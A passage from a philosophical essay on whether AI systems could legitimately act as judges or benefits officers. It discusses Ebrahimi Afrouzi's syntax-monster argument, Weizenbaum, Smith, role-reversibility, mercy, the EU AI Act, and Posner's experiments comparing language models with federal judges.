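Block anticipated this objection and replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition. If something could give sensible answers to everything and still not be intelligent, then intelligence can't just be the capacity to give sensible answers. The count doesn't affect that argument. Hanoch Ben-Yami challenges it differently in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's lack of intelligence depends on its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

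The count also doesn't show what a language model does instead of looking things up. Block suggested that a hybrid machine, combining a modest store of conversations with a bag of tricks, might imitate an ordinary, easily bored person quite well. He was thinking of tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which answered a remark about someone's father by asking what else came to mind when they thought of him. A program could therefore be far too small to be Block's machine and still understand very little.

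The number of possible cases also depends on whether people can write what they like. If the benefits office reduces every late form to twenty yes-or-no boxes, there are only 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible cases, and a table of verdicts for all of them would fit on a phone. An office that wants to know whether its program merely looks up answers should first check how much of the claimant's story the form records.

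### The Martian and the syntax monster

The count does not apply to another of Block's machines, which works out the paths of all the elementary particles in your body and uses them to type whatever you would have typed. When you do philosophy, it produces the same words, but Block thought it was only computing trajectories. He admitted that he didn't have room to complete the argument.

Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi gives a similar creature a job as a judge. Most legal objections to machine judges depend on what machines do badly. Paar (2026), for instance, argues that they lack the evaluative skill and the grasp of social context that judging takes, and machines might acquire these. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, sets aside such problems as accuracy and transparency, which people can at least imagine solving, and asks whether law made by AI could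 keep the legitimacy of law made by people. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi grants the machine a perfect record and still rejects it. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. In a universe where physics determines everything, a Martian who knows all the physics predicts a human judge's decisions word for word from the arrangement of particles and forces.
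2. In a universe where patterns in existing texts determine future texts, a "syntax monster" predicts the decisions word for word from those patterns.
3. In any legal system worth having, a decision needs a rationale. The basis on which the judge made it must at least be the sort of thing that could justify it, even if it fails to.
4. Arrangements of particles or letters are not that sort of thing. If the Martian and the monster replace the judges, their decisions have no rationale, although every word is the same.
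5. All AI that works from data, however advanced, reaches its outputs through correlations and perhaps causal inferences, and these can't justify a decision either.
6. So the decisions of an AI judge have no rationale, and people should not accept them as law.

His example is a ruling that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings. Tom asks why. The Martian's honest answer is that the arrangement of particles meant a human court's printer would have produced this ruling. The monster's honest answer is that certain strings of letters regularly follow others. Neither answer explains why Tom *ought* to pay, which is what he wanted to know. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and leave. He could do the same if a human judge's only explanation was that she had missed lunch.

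The same monster could replace an economist who publishes daily market forecasts, and nothing would be lost, because her own forecasts rest on causes and correlations. It could also write tomorrow's review of a novel in place of Anna, a newspaper critic, if her editor cared only about the text. The second example is less convincing, because many readers would feel cheated if they learned that Anna's damning review came from someone with no opinion of the book. They may want reasons from a critic for much the same purpose as Tom wants them from a judge, although a critic can't order anyone to pay money.

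The argument doesn't depend on Searle. Ebrahimi Afrouzi will suppose that the monster fully understands the meaning of its judgments, that computers may become conscious, and that engineers can explain everything a program does. On his account, a machine could understand the grieving claimant perfectly and still be unfit to decide her case if it used that understanding only to predict what an officer would say.

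In another way he asks for very little. A judge who mechanically applies a bad rule passes, because "there is a rule" is at least an attempt to justify the result. He says even a tyrant's whim passes, though it usually fails to justify anything. He offers the low bar as a strength, since any human court can meet it, but it is unclear what meeting it is worth. The claimant would surely rather have her case decided by an accurate predictor of fair-minded officers than by an official who dislikes her face. If she is entitled to reasons, she is entitled to decent ones, and he hasn't yet explained why his argument should favour the tyrant over the monster.

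### Reasons found afterwards

Volokh would let the program decide if its opinions persuaded a blind panel, regardless of how it produced them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi agrees that a machine's opinion could be as persuasive as a judge's, since he assumes that the two are worded identically. But he thinks the machine's opinion would be a justification that someone *could* give for the decision, which the machine made on some other basis. Tom can admire the opinion and still complain that nobody decided his case for the reasons it gave.

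The best part of Ebrahimi Afrouzi's paper explains why Tom should care how a decision was made even if the result is defensible. In many cases there is no single right outcome. Two careful officers could read the claimant's note, weigh the month at the deathbed against the renewed car insurance, and reach opposite decisions with good arguments for each. When she loses such a case, the result is right partly because it came from a procedure that decides on reasons and that people could defend in advance. If the program really refused her because short notes correlate with refusals, she has a grievance, even though a fair officer might also have refused.

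That explains what is wrong with deciding on an irrelevant basis, but it doesn't show that only reasons can make a procedure defensible in advance. People accept drawing lots for scarce school places, even though there is no reason why one child is picked over another. A government might similarly defend a program because it treats like cases alike and makes fewer mistakes than human officers. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that judging someone differs from rationing places. He'd probably be right, but the difference would have to come from what the state owes a person when it judges her, which his low bar does little to explain.

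He also considers letting a human judge check the machine's decisions. If she decides every case afresh, her decision has a rationale and the machine is redundant. Reviewing only the appeals wouldn't help, because every loser could appeal on the ground that the machine had no rationale. He adds that a tired reviewer may simply approve the machine's decision. The human arbitrators who issue the American Arbitration Association's machine-drafted awards face the same dilemma. On his view, they need to make up their own minds before they sign.

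### Causes in the judge and causes in the machine

The fifth step is the weakest. A neuroscientist could in principle describe a human judge's decision entirely in terms of cells and chemicals, as the Martian does, with no mention of law. If the judge can still have reasons when her decision is described this way, it is unclear why a machine can't have them when its decision is described in terms of correlations.

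Ebrahimi Afrouzi first replies that the objection proves too much. If it showed that human judges also lack reasons, it would undermine courts altogether and give nobody grounds for appointing a machine. This reply works against a critic who thinks that neither judges nor machines have reasons. A better critic accepts that judges have reasons and infers that something can have reasons even if a complete description of it leaves them out. Finding such a description of a machine therefore doesn't settle whether the machine has reasons.

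He next replies that the objection compares the wrong levels. The counterpart of brain cells is the electricity in a computer's circuits. The program's statistical processing is at a higher level than the circuits, as the judge's reasoning is at a higher level than her brain cells, so the fair comparison is between statistics and reasoning. He is right to compare like with like, but he assumes that no description of the program above the statistical level could be true, which is what he needs to prove. Someone could also describe the officer statistically, as a system that raises its estimate of a claimant's honesty when the dates in her note match the hospital's. That description may be accurate, and it is compatible with saying that the officer believed the claimant because the dates matched.

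Ebrahimi Afrouzi then appeals to what he calls a widespread consensus that normative reasoning, unlike an algorithm, can't be reduced to the physical processes beneath it. One familiar argument for that consensus is that creatures with quite different brains could have the same thought. But the same algorithm can also run on quite different hardware, as in Searle's example of a program run on water pipes and valves. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Ebrahimi Afrouzi's claim elsewhere that his case assumes nothing about how brains work. He cites Dennett for support, but Dennett applied the intentional stance to machines as well as people.

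That leaves his positive case for the fifth step, that an AI "decides" only in a metaphorical sense, by predicting what people would regard as right. His example is a program that removes hate speech from a social network by predicting which posts a human moderator would flag. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues found that such programs do better when the people who label the training posts say whether each post *breaks the rule* than when they say whether it *contains hate speech*, because people are more lenient when judging whether a post breaks the rule. Ebrahimi Afrouzi takes this to be typical of progress in AI, in which developers find a better predictor but the program is still predicting rather than deciding.

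This describes how developers train and score the program, not how the program gets its answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the name "Redescription Fallacy" for the inference that a system can't model a cognitive capacity merely because one can describe its operations as statistical calculations or next-token predictions. The paper is about cognitive science, not law, but the fifth step is much the same inference. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that training a system to predict the next word doesn't make it only a predictor of words. Law students also learn by trying to match the answers of examiners and appeal courts, who correct them when they miss, yet nobody concludes that a judge educated this way can only predict examiners.

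Ebrahimi Afrouzi knows how the Martian and the monster decide because he made them up, and he acknowledges that his thought experiment limits them to one method by stipulation. But people have to investigate how a real program, such as a language model, decides, and researchers have begun to collect evidence on what drives its decisions.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi also claims that AI can't even follow a rule mechanically. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five relevant experiments. In at least some language models, judgments about whether someone had broken a rule depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose, much as people's judgments do. The pattern held in newly written cases and when the researchers reworded the instructions, which makes it less likely that the models were repeating stored verdicts or reacting to quirks of the prompt. These results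 alone can't refute Ebrahimi Afrouzi, because he already grants that a machine might match human judgments perfectly.

His argument survives in a narrower form. A recruit at the benefits office might read each note and ask only what her supervisor would say. She may notice that the claimant never saw the letter, but she uses that fact only to predict the supervisor's decision, not as a reason to accept the form. Her decisions would be excellent as long as his were, but she would also inherit any long-standing prejudice of his and have no way of thinking that he might be wrong. Winch's point about mistakes applies exactly to her. A program that works as she does lacks something that a judge should have. How many programs work that way is an open question, as is whether some do so only in certain cases.

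Human judges don't always have a settled reason to offer either, because they are sometimes unsure what they ought to do. Cox (2026) uses this to cast doubt on arguments that reserve judging for humans because only humans can give the required explanations. It is a problem for anyone who demands a full explanation, but less of a problem for Ebrahimi Afrouzi's view, because a judge who is torn between two principles is still thinking about principles.

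Juries raise the one objection he says he may need to go on worrying about. They deliver verdicts without explanation, they deliberate in secret, and their members may agree for different reasons. He sketches some answers without fully defending them. One is that each juror has a reason for her own vote, even if the jury as a whole has none. Another is that juries settle questions of fact, which need no normative rationale, and he accepts that this might let a machine sit on a jury. The second answer would also split the benefits officer's job, since a machine could decide whether the claimant knew that the letter was in the pile, but only a person could decide whether her ignorance amounted to good cause.

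Even that division might not hold. Ebrahimi Afrouzi has no objection to breathalysers and traffic lights, because the law makes the demand and refers to the device, as when it tells drivers to stop at a red light. But a parliament could pass a law telling officers to accept a late form whenever the program's output is "accept". An officer who obeyed it would have a rule to cite, which is all the rationale Ebrahimi Afrouzi asks for. He could object that a breathalyser measures something, whereas this program would settle what the claimant deserves. That seems a good objection to the law, but it is about which questions a state may hand over to a device, and the claimant could raise it whether or not the program had reasons of its own.

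## The view that an official must share the life of those judged

Suppose the program in the benefits office did decide for good reasons. It accepts the late form because the claimant didn't know the letter was in the pile, and because nobody should have to sort post at a deathbed. Some people would still object that the program has never had a father, loses nothing if the claimant can't pay her rent, and will never have to submit a form itself. They think some offices should be held only by people who take part in the life they judge.

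The objection combines three claims, which writers on the subject often run together:

- An official must have lived a human life, because only that teaches what is at stake in a case.
- An official must have something at stake, so that getting the decision right matters to them.
- An official must be liable to the same kind of judgment as the people they judge.

Someone can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A king who has lost his father and agonises over every petition, but whom no court may try, fails only the requirement of liability. An officer who may need benefits herself next year but doesn't care whether she gets today's cases right fails only the requirement of a stake.

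### Weizenbaum on a life lived

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, made the best-known case for lived experience in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, and it alarmed Weizenbaum that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. He was also answering John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and had answered "nothing".

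Weizenbaum thought people learn a great deal that they never put into words, because they have bodies, start life helpless, and grow up among others who love or neglect them. He allowed that a program like Schank's might represent the meaning of an invitation to dinner, but he couldn't see how it would recognise a shy young man's longing for love in it. The claimant's note presents a similar problem. She wrote only that she had left her post unopened. Someone who has sat with a dying parent knows how a week can pass unnoticed, and that renewing the car insurance may have been the one thing she could still manage.

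Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short account of Weizenbaum's book, explains his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation that somebody could eventually program, while choosing takes judgment, which can include emotions and other things that aren't mathematical. *The Limits of Computation* notes that Weizenbaum wanted limits on what people *ought* to give computers to do. He accepted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but he thought it would do so on a basis nobody should accept. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's Tom has much the same complaint about his ten shillings.

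It is hard to say which experience an official needs. If she must have lived through the very thing she is judging, a 23-year-old officer whose parents are both alive can't decide this case, and most officers can't decide most cases about disability. Weizenbaum partly agreed with this stricter requirement, since he thought every culture had matters that no outsider could responsibly decide. If any human life will do, the young officer qualifies, presumably because she has lost other things and can work out the rest from what people tell her. But then she relies partly on what she learns from others, which is how a language model learns everything it knows about grief. Experiments on people who haven't led the life in question could test how far such learning can go.

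Experience can also mislead. An officer who answered all her letters while her own father was dying may be harder on the claimant than a colleague who has no idea what it is like.

Paar's case against machine judges is partly of this kind. She argues that judges need social skills to establish what happened, and that machines differ from people in these skills in kind as well as degree, so further improvement won't close the gap. Machines may work in a fundamentally different way, but it would take evidence to show that they must therefore learn less from a witness.

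### Smith on having something at stake

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, asked for *judgment*, which no amount of information would supply. He contrasts it with what computers do, which he calls *reckoning*, after Thomas Hobbes's maxim that reason is nothing but reckoning. He set out the contrast briefly in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, in Scientific American.

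Early AI programs reasoned in many steps from a few tidy facts, while newer deep-learning systems find weak patterns in huge amounts of data. Smith thinks the newer systems cope much better with a messy world, but that both kinds only manipulate the representations they receive. A system with judgment is concerned with the world itself, and it defers to the world when its representations turn out to be wrong. If Smith seemed to see his coffee cup leap two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, somebody had jostled the desk, or there was an earthquake, and he would try to find the mistake.

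In the benefits office, the hospital's records might give a discharge date three days after the date of death. An officer who wants to know what happened rings the hospital, but one who only processes the file may notice that the dates don't match the claimant's note and refuse her.

Smith thinks a system can make this kind of judgment only if it is vulnerable to real threats and cares about what it is thinking about. It must "give a damn", as the philosopher John Haugeland put it. Smith adds that people entrust childcare to adults for a similar reason. A child left in charge might let a catastrophe happen and protest that he did everything he was told, because nobody can list in advance everything that matters.

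The coffee cup example doesn't show that judgment requires having a stake. A program can also flag a discharge after death as a likely clerical error and ask somebody to check, without being afraid of anything. Smith could reply that programs catch only the kinds of error they have met before, whereas someone who cares keeps looking, but testers could check that. If machines proved good at noticing when their picture of a case was wrong, having a stake would seem to be one way of acquiring good judgment rather than a necessary part of it. Smith's verdict also covers only deep-learning systems, however fast or well trained they become, and leaves open whether another kind of machine could have judgment.

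Courts take care to keep judges' stakes out of their decisions. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists disinterestedness and emotional discipline among the qualities people want in a judge. She shouldn't own stock in a company she is judging, and she should set aside her sympathies. A defender of Smith can answer that these are stakes in who wins, while Smith wants the official to have a stake in getting the decision right. An officer has that stake if wrongly stopping someone's rent would trouble her. The two kinds of stake are harder to separate in practice, because an officer who worries about her refusals but never about mistaken payments will start to accept too many forms. This also leaves open whether an official could know what a claimant values without caring about it.

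Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, draws on Smith in an article prompted by the 2026 film *Mercy*. In the film, an AI judge will execute a police officer unless he lowers his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92% within ninety minutes. Chakravarti thinks such a score distorts what jurors do with doubt. An AI tool measures how much uncertainty there is, while jurors have to work out what kind of doubt they have and whether it calls for more discussion or means the evidence is insufficient. They also feel the gravity of possibly hurting an innocent person and imagine themselves in the defendant's place.

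Chakravarti's distinction between kinds of doubt poses little difficulty for a language model, which can easily write that one point needs more discussion and another has too little evidence. Her point about the gravity of judging is stronger, but the history she cites complicates it. The legal scholar James Q. Whitman traces "reasonable doubt" to medieval Christians who feared taking on a judgment that belonged to God, and he suggests that the rule of unanimity offered jurors "moral comfort" by spreading responsibility among twelve people. On this account, the jury partly serves to make judgment easier to bear. A machine might relieve everybody of that burden at once, which is presumably what worries her.

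### Role-reversibility

A good enough machine might one day meet the demands for experience and for a stake. The American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson looked for an objection that would hold however much machines improved. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they find it plausible that people still catch disastrous errors that machines miss, but they expect that argument to weaken over time. They propose that democratic equality requires *role-reversibility*. Those who make decisions should themselves be subject to the effects of decisions, and there should be a meaningful sense in which they could always change places with those they judge.

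Frank Pasquale, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, quotes its account of what each party should be able to say. The official should be able to say that the decision reflects constraints we have decided to impose on ourselves, and that another person happens to have to answer to them in this case. The person judged should be able to say that we exercise this process ourselves, and that another person happens to be carrying it out in this case. The article's main example is the criminal jury, whose members could have been on trial, while the defendant could have been on somebody else's jury.

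This requirement differs in kind from the other two. A program might understand the claimant better than her sister does, and care about her too, if programs can care. It would still fail, because it couldn't truthfully say that it might have been the one with the unopened post. Even a rather obtuse juror would meet the requirement, because he might have been in the place of the person he judges. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that role-reversibility has intrinsic value, whether or not it ever makes a decision more accurate. Their argument would therefore stand even if Volokh's panel preferred the machine's opinions every time.

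The claims are easy to conflate, as Pasquale's review shows. He endorses the argument from democratic equality, but also writes that the state owes people a hearing before someone who can understand and experience "on a visceral level" the boredom of a prison stay or the need that follows a loss of benefits. That is closer to Weizenbaum's demand, which a machine with the right inner life might meet without being subject to the law it applied.

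Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants. They address this remark to "the sci-fi enthusiasts among us", but it shows that they object to a one-sided relationship, in which machines judge people without facing judgment themselves. That could in principle change.

Meeting the condition would take more than a statute that lets people sue programs. Pasquale doubts that anyone could truly punish a robot, since it would only simulate remorse on its way to jail. If he is right, a machine can be a real defendant only when something matters to it, which is Smith's requirement again. Pasquale also cites a warning from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that corporations might use robots with legal personality as shields against liability. The machine would also have to exist long enough for a court to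 hold it to a ruling. *What is it like to be a Judge* points out that a developer may retrain or replace the model that decided a case before anyone hears the appeal. Even a machine that dreaded deletion would have no rent to lose. Role-reversibility might require it to face the same sort of loss as the claimant, or only to be subject to the same courts, and the slogan about robot defendants leaves unclear which.

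### Officials who will never change places

Many human officials are in no real danger of facing what they impose. A judge with a good salary and a pension will probably never claim housing benefit. Defenders of role-reversibility can say that the rules would apply to her if she lost her money, and that only luck separates her from the claimant. This is harder to say where the law rules out the exchange of roles. A judge who is a citizen can order a foreigner's deportation, but no court can order hers while she remains a citizen. A judge in a juvenile court is too old to appear there as a defendant. She was once a child, which may be enough, but a judge who was born a citizen has not been in the foreigner's position.

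So either the principle rules out immigration courts staffed by citizens, or it requires only that judges live under broadly similar laws. A believer in democracy could accept ruling out those courts, since the people facing deportation usually had no vote on the rules. The weaker requirement is easier to meet, including for a machine if the law ever placed duties on machines.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) defends a related value, which he calls reciprocity, that avoids this difficulty. Citizens guide their conduct by the law, officials guide their decisions by the same law, and each can recognise that the other is doing so. At a hearing, the parties argue that they kept to the law, and the judge's reasons can show that she considered their arguments. A judge and a person facing deportation can have this relationship even if they could never change places.

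Tasioulas also values answerability, which means that somebody stands behind the decision in this particular case. The people who designed or bought a program answer for it in a more diffuse way, to everyone it affects. He thinks a litigant can value a judge's answerability even while believing she got the case wrong. The Nation (2026) makes a similar complaint, that robot judges can't reproduce the feeling of having one's argument heard. Tasioulas's version is stronger, because a program might well produce that feeling.

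Tasioulas considers the objection that he is comparing machines with ideal judges, when real ones are often opaque and rationalise their decisions afterwards. He replies that answerability and reciprocity are at least possible with human judges, so people can reasonably hope for them. That possibility does little for a claimant whose officer never reads the notes. Tasioulas accepts that gains in consistency and efficiency must also be weighed, and that the answer may vary from one area of law to another. His objection also depends on what machines can do. He thinks that neither present systems nor the more general ones that researchers anticipate can stand back from a set of options and commit themselves to one. A machine that could do this would meet that part of his objection, but it would still fail the test of role-reversibility.

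### Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), who himself opposes machine judges, attacked the principle of role-reversibility in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. A year later he published his own argument about rationales in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He regards role-reversibility as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. In his view, the form and the ends go together when people judge one another, so democracy needs judges who could change places with the judged, but a state with machine judges might achieve the same ends in another way.

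One purpose of requiring officials to share the life of those they judge might be to restrain cruelty. People who may one day be tried themselves have a motive to keep punishments bearable. A program has no such motive, but it doesn't lose its temper either, and the legislators who set the penalties are still liable to them. Another purpose might be to prevent officials from becoming a ruling class, but a program has no friends or children to favor. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automation can promote freedom and equality, because people are free and equal when nobody dominates them, and automated systems reduce the need for officials' discretion. A claimant, for example, would no longer have to please the official handling the claim.

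But people still choose the program, set its thresholds and decide when to change it. Wiener feared that such a group would use its machines to tighten control over everyone else, and Pasquale observes that some of the greatest enthusiasm for computed judgments comes from authoritarian legal systems. Taking discretion away from the officer may only move it to a department that claimants never see. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could still be right that the ends *may* be achievable under machine judges, but somebody would have to show how.

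Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can also answer that he has left out what they care about most, the relationship itself. We can test this with their two statements. If a parliament adopts a program by vote and puts its own members under it, the claimant can agree that these are constraints we have imposed on ourselves. But she can't say that another person happens to be carrying out the process today, because a program is doing it. Something does seem to be lost, though it is hard to argue about how much it matters. The loss will seem serious to people who value self-government as something they do, but slight to those who value it for its results. It also seems greater in a jury trial, where ordinary citizens take turns, than in a benefits office with a permanent staff.

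### Mercy

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's opponents, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), published *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* in the same journal and on the same day as his reply. They argue that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. They place the idea in a tradition of thought about criminal justice that includes Anaximander, Aristotle and Seneca. Role-reversibility can encourage mercy because someone who thinks "that could have been me" has a motive to let another person off. If Henderson and Brennan-Marquez are right about all of this, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply fails for at least one end, mercy.

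Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject in a lecture in February 2026. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he started from the idea that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it. He concluded that even if machines help make decisions more consistent or more just, the merciful part of judgment will be "far harder to automate". His argument supports this claim better than it would support calling automation impossible, because a model that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state a rule. Given enough old cases, it could learn roughly when officials had let people off, and treat similar people the same way.

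Anyone arguing that automated mercy is impossible would also have to claim that leniency counts as mercy only when it comes from someone who could rightly have insisted on the penalty and chose not to. Debt forgiveness works this way, because only the creditor can forgive. On this view, a program that waived a penalty would be carrying out the state's leniency policy rather than showing mercy, however kind the result. That may be the right account of mercy, but it doesn't show that the person spared the penalty has lost anything she should mind losing, and Volokh would say she hasn't.

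Mercy also matters less to the claimant with the unopened post than it might seem. If she had good cause, the officer does her justice by accepting her form. She would need mercy only if she had read the letter and ignored it, and the officer might have no power to grant it. The argument from mercy would therefore reserve pardons, and perhaps some sentencing, for people, but leave most of a benefits office's work open to machines. Even in criminal cases, mercy has critics. Tasioulas, who defends mercy, notes that Kant thought extending it to offenders was the highest injustice except in a few narrow cases. Leniency that no rule explains may also go most often to people who remind the official of herself.

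### The final decision in European law

In a recital to the European Union's AI Act of 2024, legislators wrote that AI tools can support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains the purpose of a law and doesn't bind anyone by itself. The binding part of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research facts and law or apply the law to the facts. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and override their output. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits are also high-risk, but the sentence about final decisions concerns only judges.

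That wording is compatible with all three claims, though they imply different duties for the human judge. If she is there for her experience, or because the outcome matters to her, she has to think the case through, since signing a machine's draft unread would use neither her experience nor her concern for the outcome. If she is there because she is liable to the same law as the parties, her signature might be enough. The phrase "human-driven" could cover both arrangements.

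## Whether the work needs understanding, and whether understanding would be enough

How much understanding an office needs depends first on what the law tells the official to look for. Even a judge who makes the final decision herself may not need to understand anyone. If a benefits law sets a thirty-day limit and allows no exceptions, she can refuse a form that arrives on day forty-two without knowing anything about the claimant's life.

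### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "Return the form within thirty days", fixes in advance which facts lead to which result, so the official only has to find the facts. A standard uses a general term such as "reasonable" or "good cause", and the official has to decide which facts fall under it. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, described the difference as one of timing, because lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while officials give a standard much of its content afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write and less to apply, and they are worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

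Applying the thirty-day rule takes very little understanding of people. Another rule can settle whether the thirty days start when the office posts its letter or when the letter arrives. Judging "good cause" takes much more, because it depends on what the claimant knew and what can excuse her.

Some rules need understanding too. "Accept a late form if the claimant did not know about the deadline" is a rule and contains no word like "good" or "reasonable", yet nobody can apply it without working out what the claimant knew. "Keep the archive at a suitable temperature" is a standard, but it involves nobody's perspective.

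A government can also turn a standard into rules, such as one telling officers to accept a late form if a parent died within a month of the deadline. The claimant with the unopened post would keep her rent money. So would a man who hadn't spoken to his father in twenty years and spent the month on holiday. A woman who had been nursing the aunt who brought her up would lose hers. The people who write such rules have to understand claimants well enough to foresee their excuses, but the officer at the desk no longer has to. The managers of an office that handles a million forms a year might think speed and predictability justify the wrong decisions.

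Where the standard stays, whether the job needs understanding depends partly on what understanding is. On the ability-based account, a machine that dealt well with every unfamiliar excuse would thereby understand excuses, so it makes no sense to ask whether it could do the job without understanding. On the model-based account, that is an open question, and someone would have to look inside the machine to answer it.

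The evidence on whether language models can apply standards at all is mixed. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) compared models with ordinary people on what counts as reasonable. When deciding whether somebody had been careless, some models gave more weight to social cues than to economic efficiency, as people do, although textbooks teach the opposite. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked models to interpret legal language and got much less encouraging results. Changing the format of a question could reverse the answer, and the models agreed with people only weakly or moderately.

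### The war-crimes appeal

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has compared models with judges in two experiments. Both used materials that other researchers had given to US federal judges.

The first set came from Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They gave 31 judges a simulated appeal, adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and asked whether the lower court's decision should stand. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, in which the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either agreed with a rather weak precedent or went against it. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question.

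The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the share who upheld it differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and legal policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

With only 31 judges, about fifteen for each defendant, the 95% interval around the 45-point gap extends roughly thirty points either way. Sympathy probably mattered, but the true gap could be far from 45 points. Failing to detect an effect of precedent in so few judges is also weak evidence that there was none. But when Spamann and colleagues later gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries, they could again barely detect one.

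In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the result with the judges. They then tried to make the model behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another attempt, by telling it to take sympathy into account. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

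They call GPT-4o a *formalist*, meaning a judge who decides on the legal materials alone. *Realists* hold that actual judges also respond to fairness, sympathy and social context, whatever their opinions say. Posner and Saran had another model, Claude, write a summary of the paper, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which they edited lightly. According to the summary, the failure of the prompts suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. The experiment can't show that, because the habit could just as well come from training, and Posner has since offered such an explanation. In an April 2026 lecture, summarised by the University of Chicago, he said that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. If judges are moved by a defendant's character but leave it out of their opinions, a model trained on those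 opinions will learn the precedents but not the part sympathy played.

### Law students

Spamann and Klöhn also ran their experiment on 91 students at elite American law schools. As they report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), the students followed the law and disregarded the defendant's character. The students also read the documents in a different pattern from the judges and wrote different kinds of reasons. GPT-4o's decisions closely resembled the students' decisions.

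Posner counts this against the model. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in his lecture. In *Cyber-U*, Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote the paper's version, which is that unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be a worse one.

Judges may depart from precedent because they have learned when it produces injustice, but the comparison with students doesn't show this. Experienced judges are surely better than students at many things, such as running a trial or spotting a lawyer's evasions, but they could still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. Learner drivers check their mirrors more faithfully than people who have driven for thirty years, but that doesn't make checking mirrors a beginner's error. By Posner's reasoning, any habit that judges pick up on the job would count as wisdom.

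### The car accident

The second experiment involves the difference between rules and standards. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges fifty minutes to decide a realistic but fictitious case about a car accident. Either the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. The judges had to decide which state's law applied, which could affect how much compensation the injured person got.

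In the experiment, half the judges ruled as if they sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others ruled as if they sat in South Dakota, which has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party. There were eight versions in all.

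Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. This time they found no evidence of a sympathy effect. In a 2021 version of the paper, they also reported that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a conflict-of-laws blog, they add that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide as if the rule applied.

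*Silicon Formalism*, Posner's paper on the same case, reports that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law without error in every condition, while some other models departed from it. The paper leaves open whether the error-free models are better or worse than human judges.

"Error" here means a departure from the law, and the paper concedes that this is an awkward measure for a standard. South Dakota's law asks judges to weigh a dispute's connections with each state, so a judge who weighs them differently from the researchers may be using discretion that the law gives her. The standard is also rather technical, since a judge can apply it by considering where people live and where the cars collided, without asking how anything looked to the driver. A perfect score on this case is good evidence that a program can follow legal instructions, but very little evidence of how it would judge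 whether a claimant had good cause.

### Impartial or blind

Jason Willick, a Washington Post columnist whom Norton and Rapoport quote, wrote that the war-crimes result shows either the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom", and he thought these might be the same thing.

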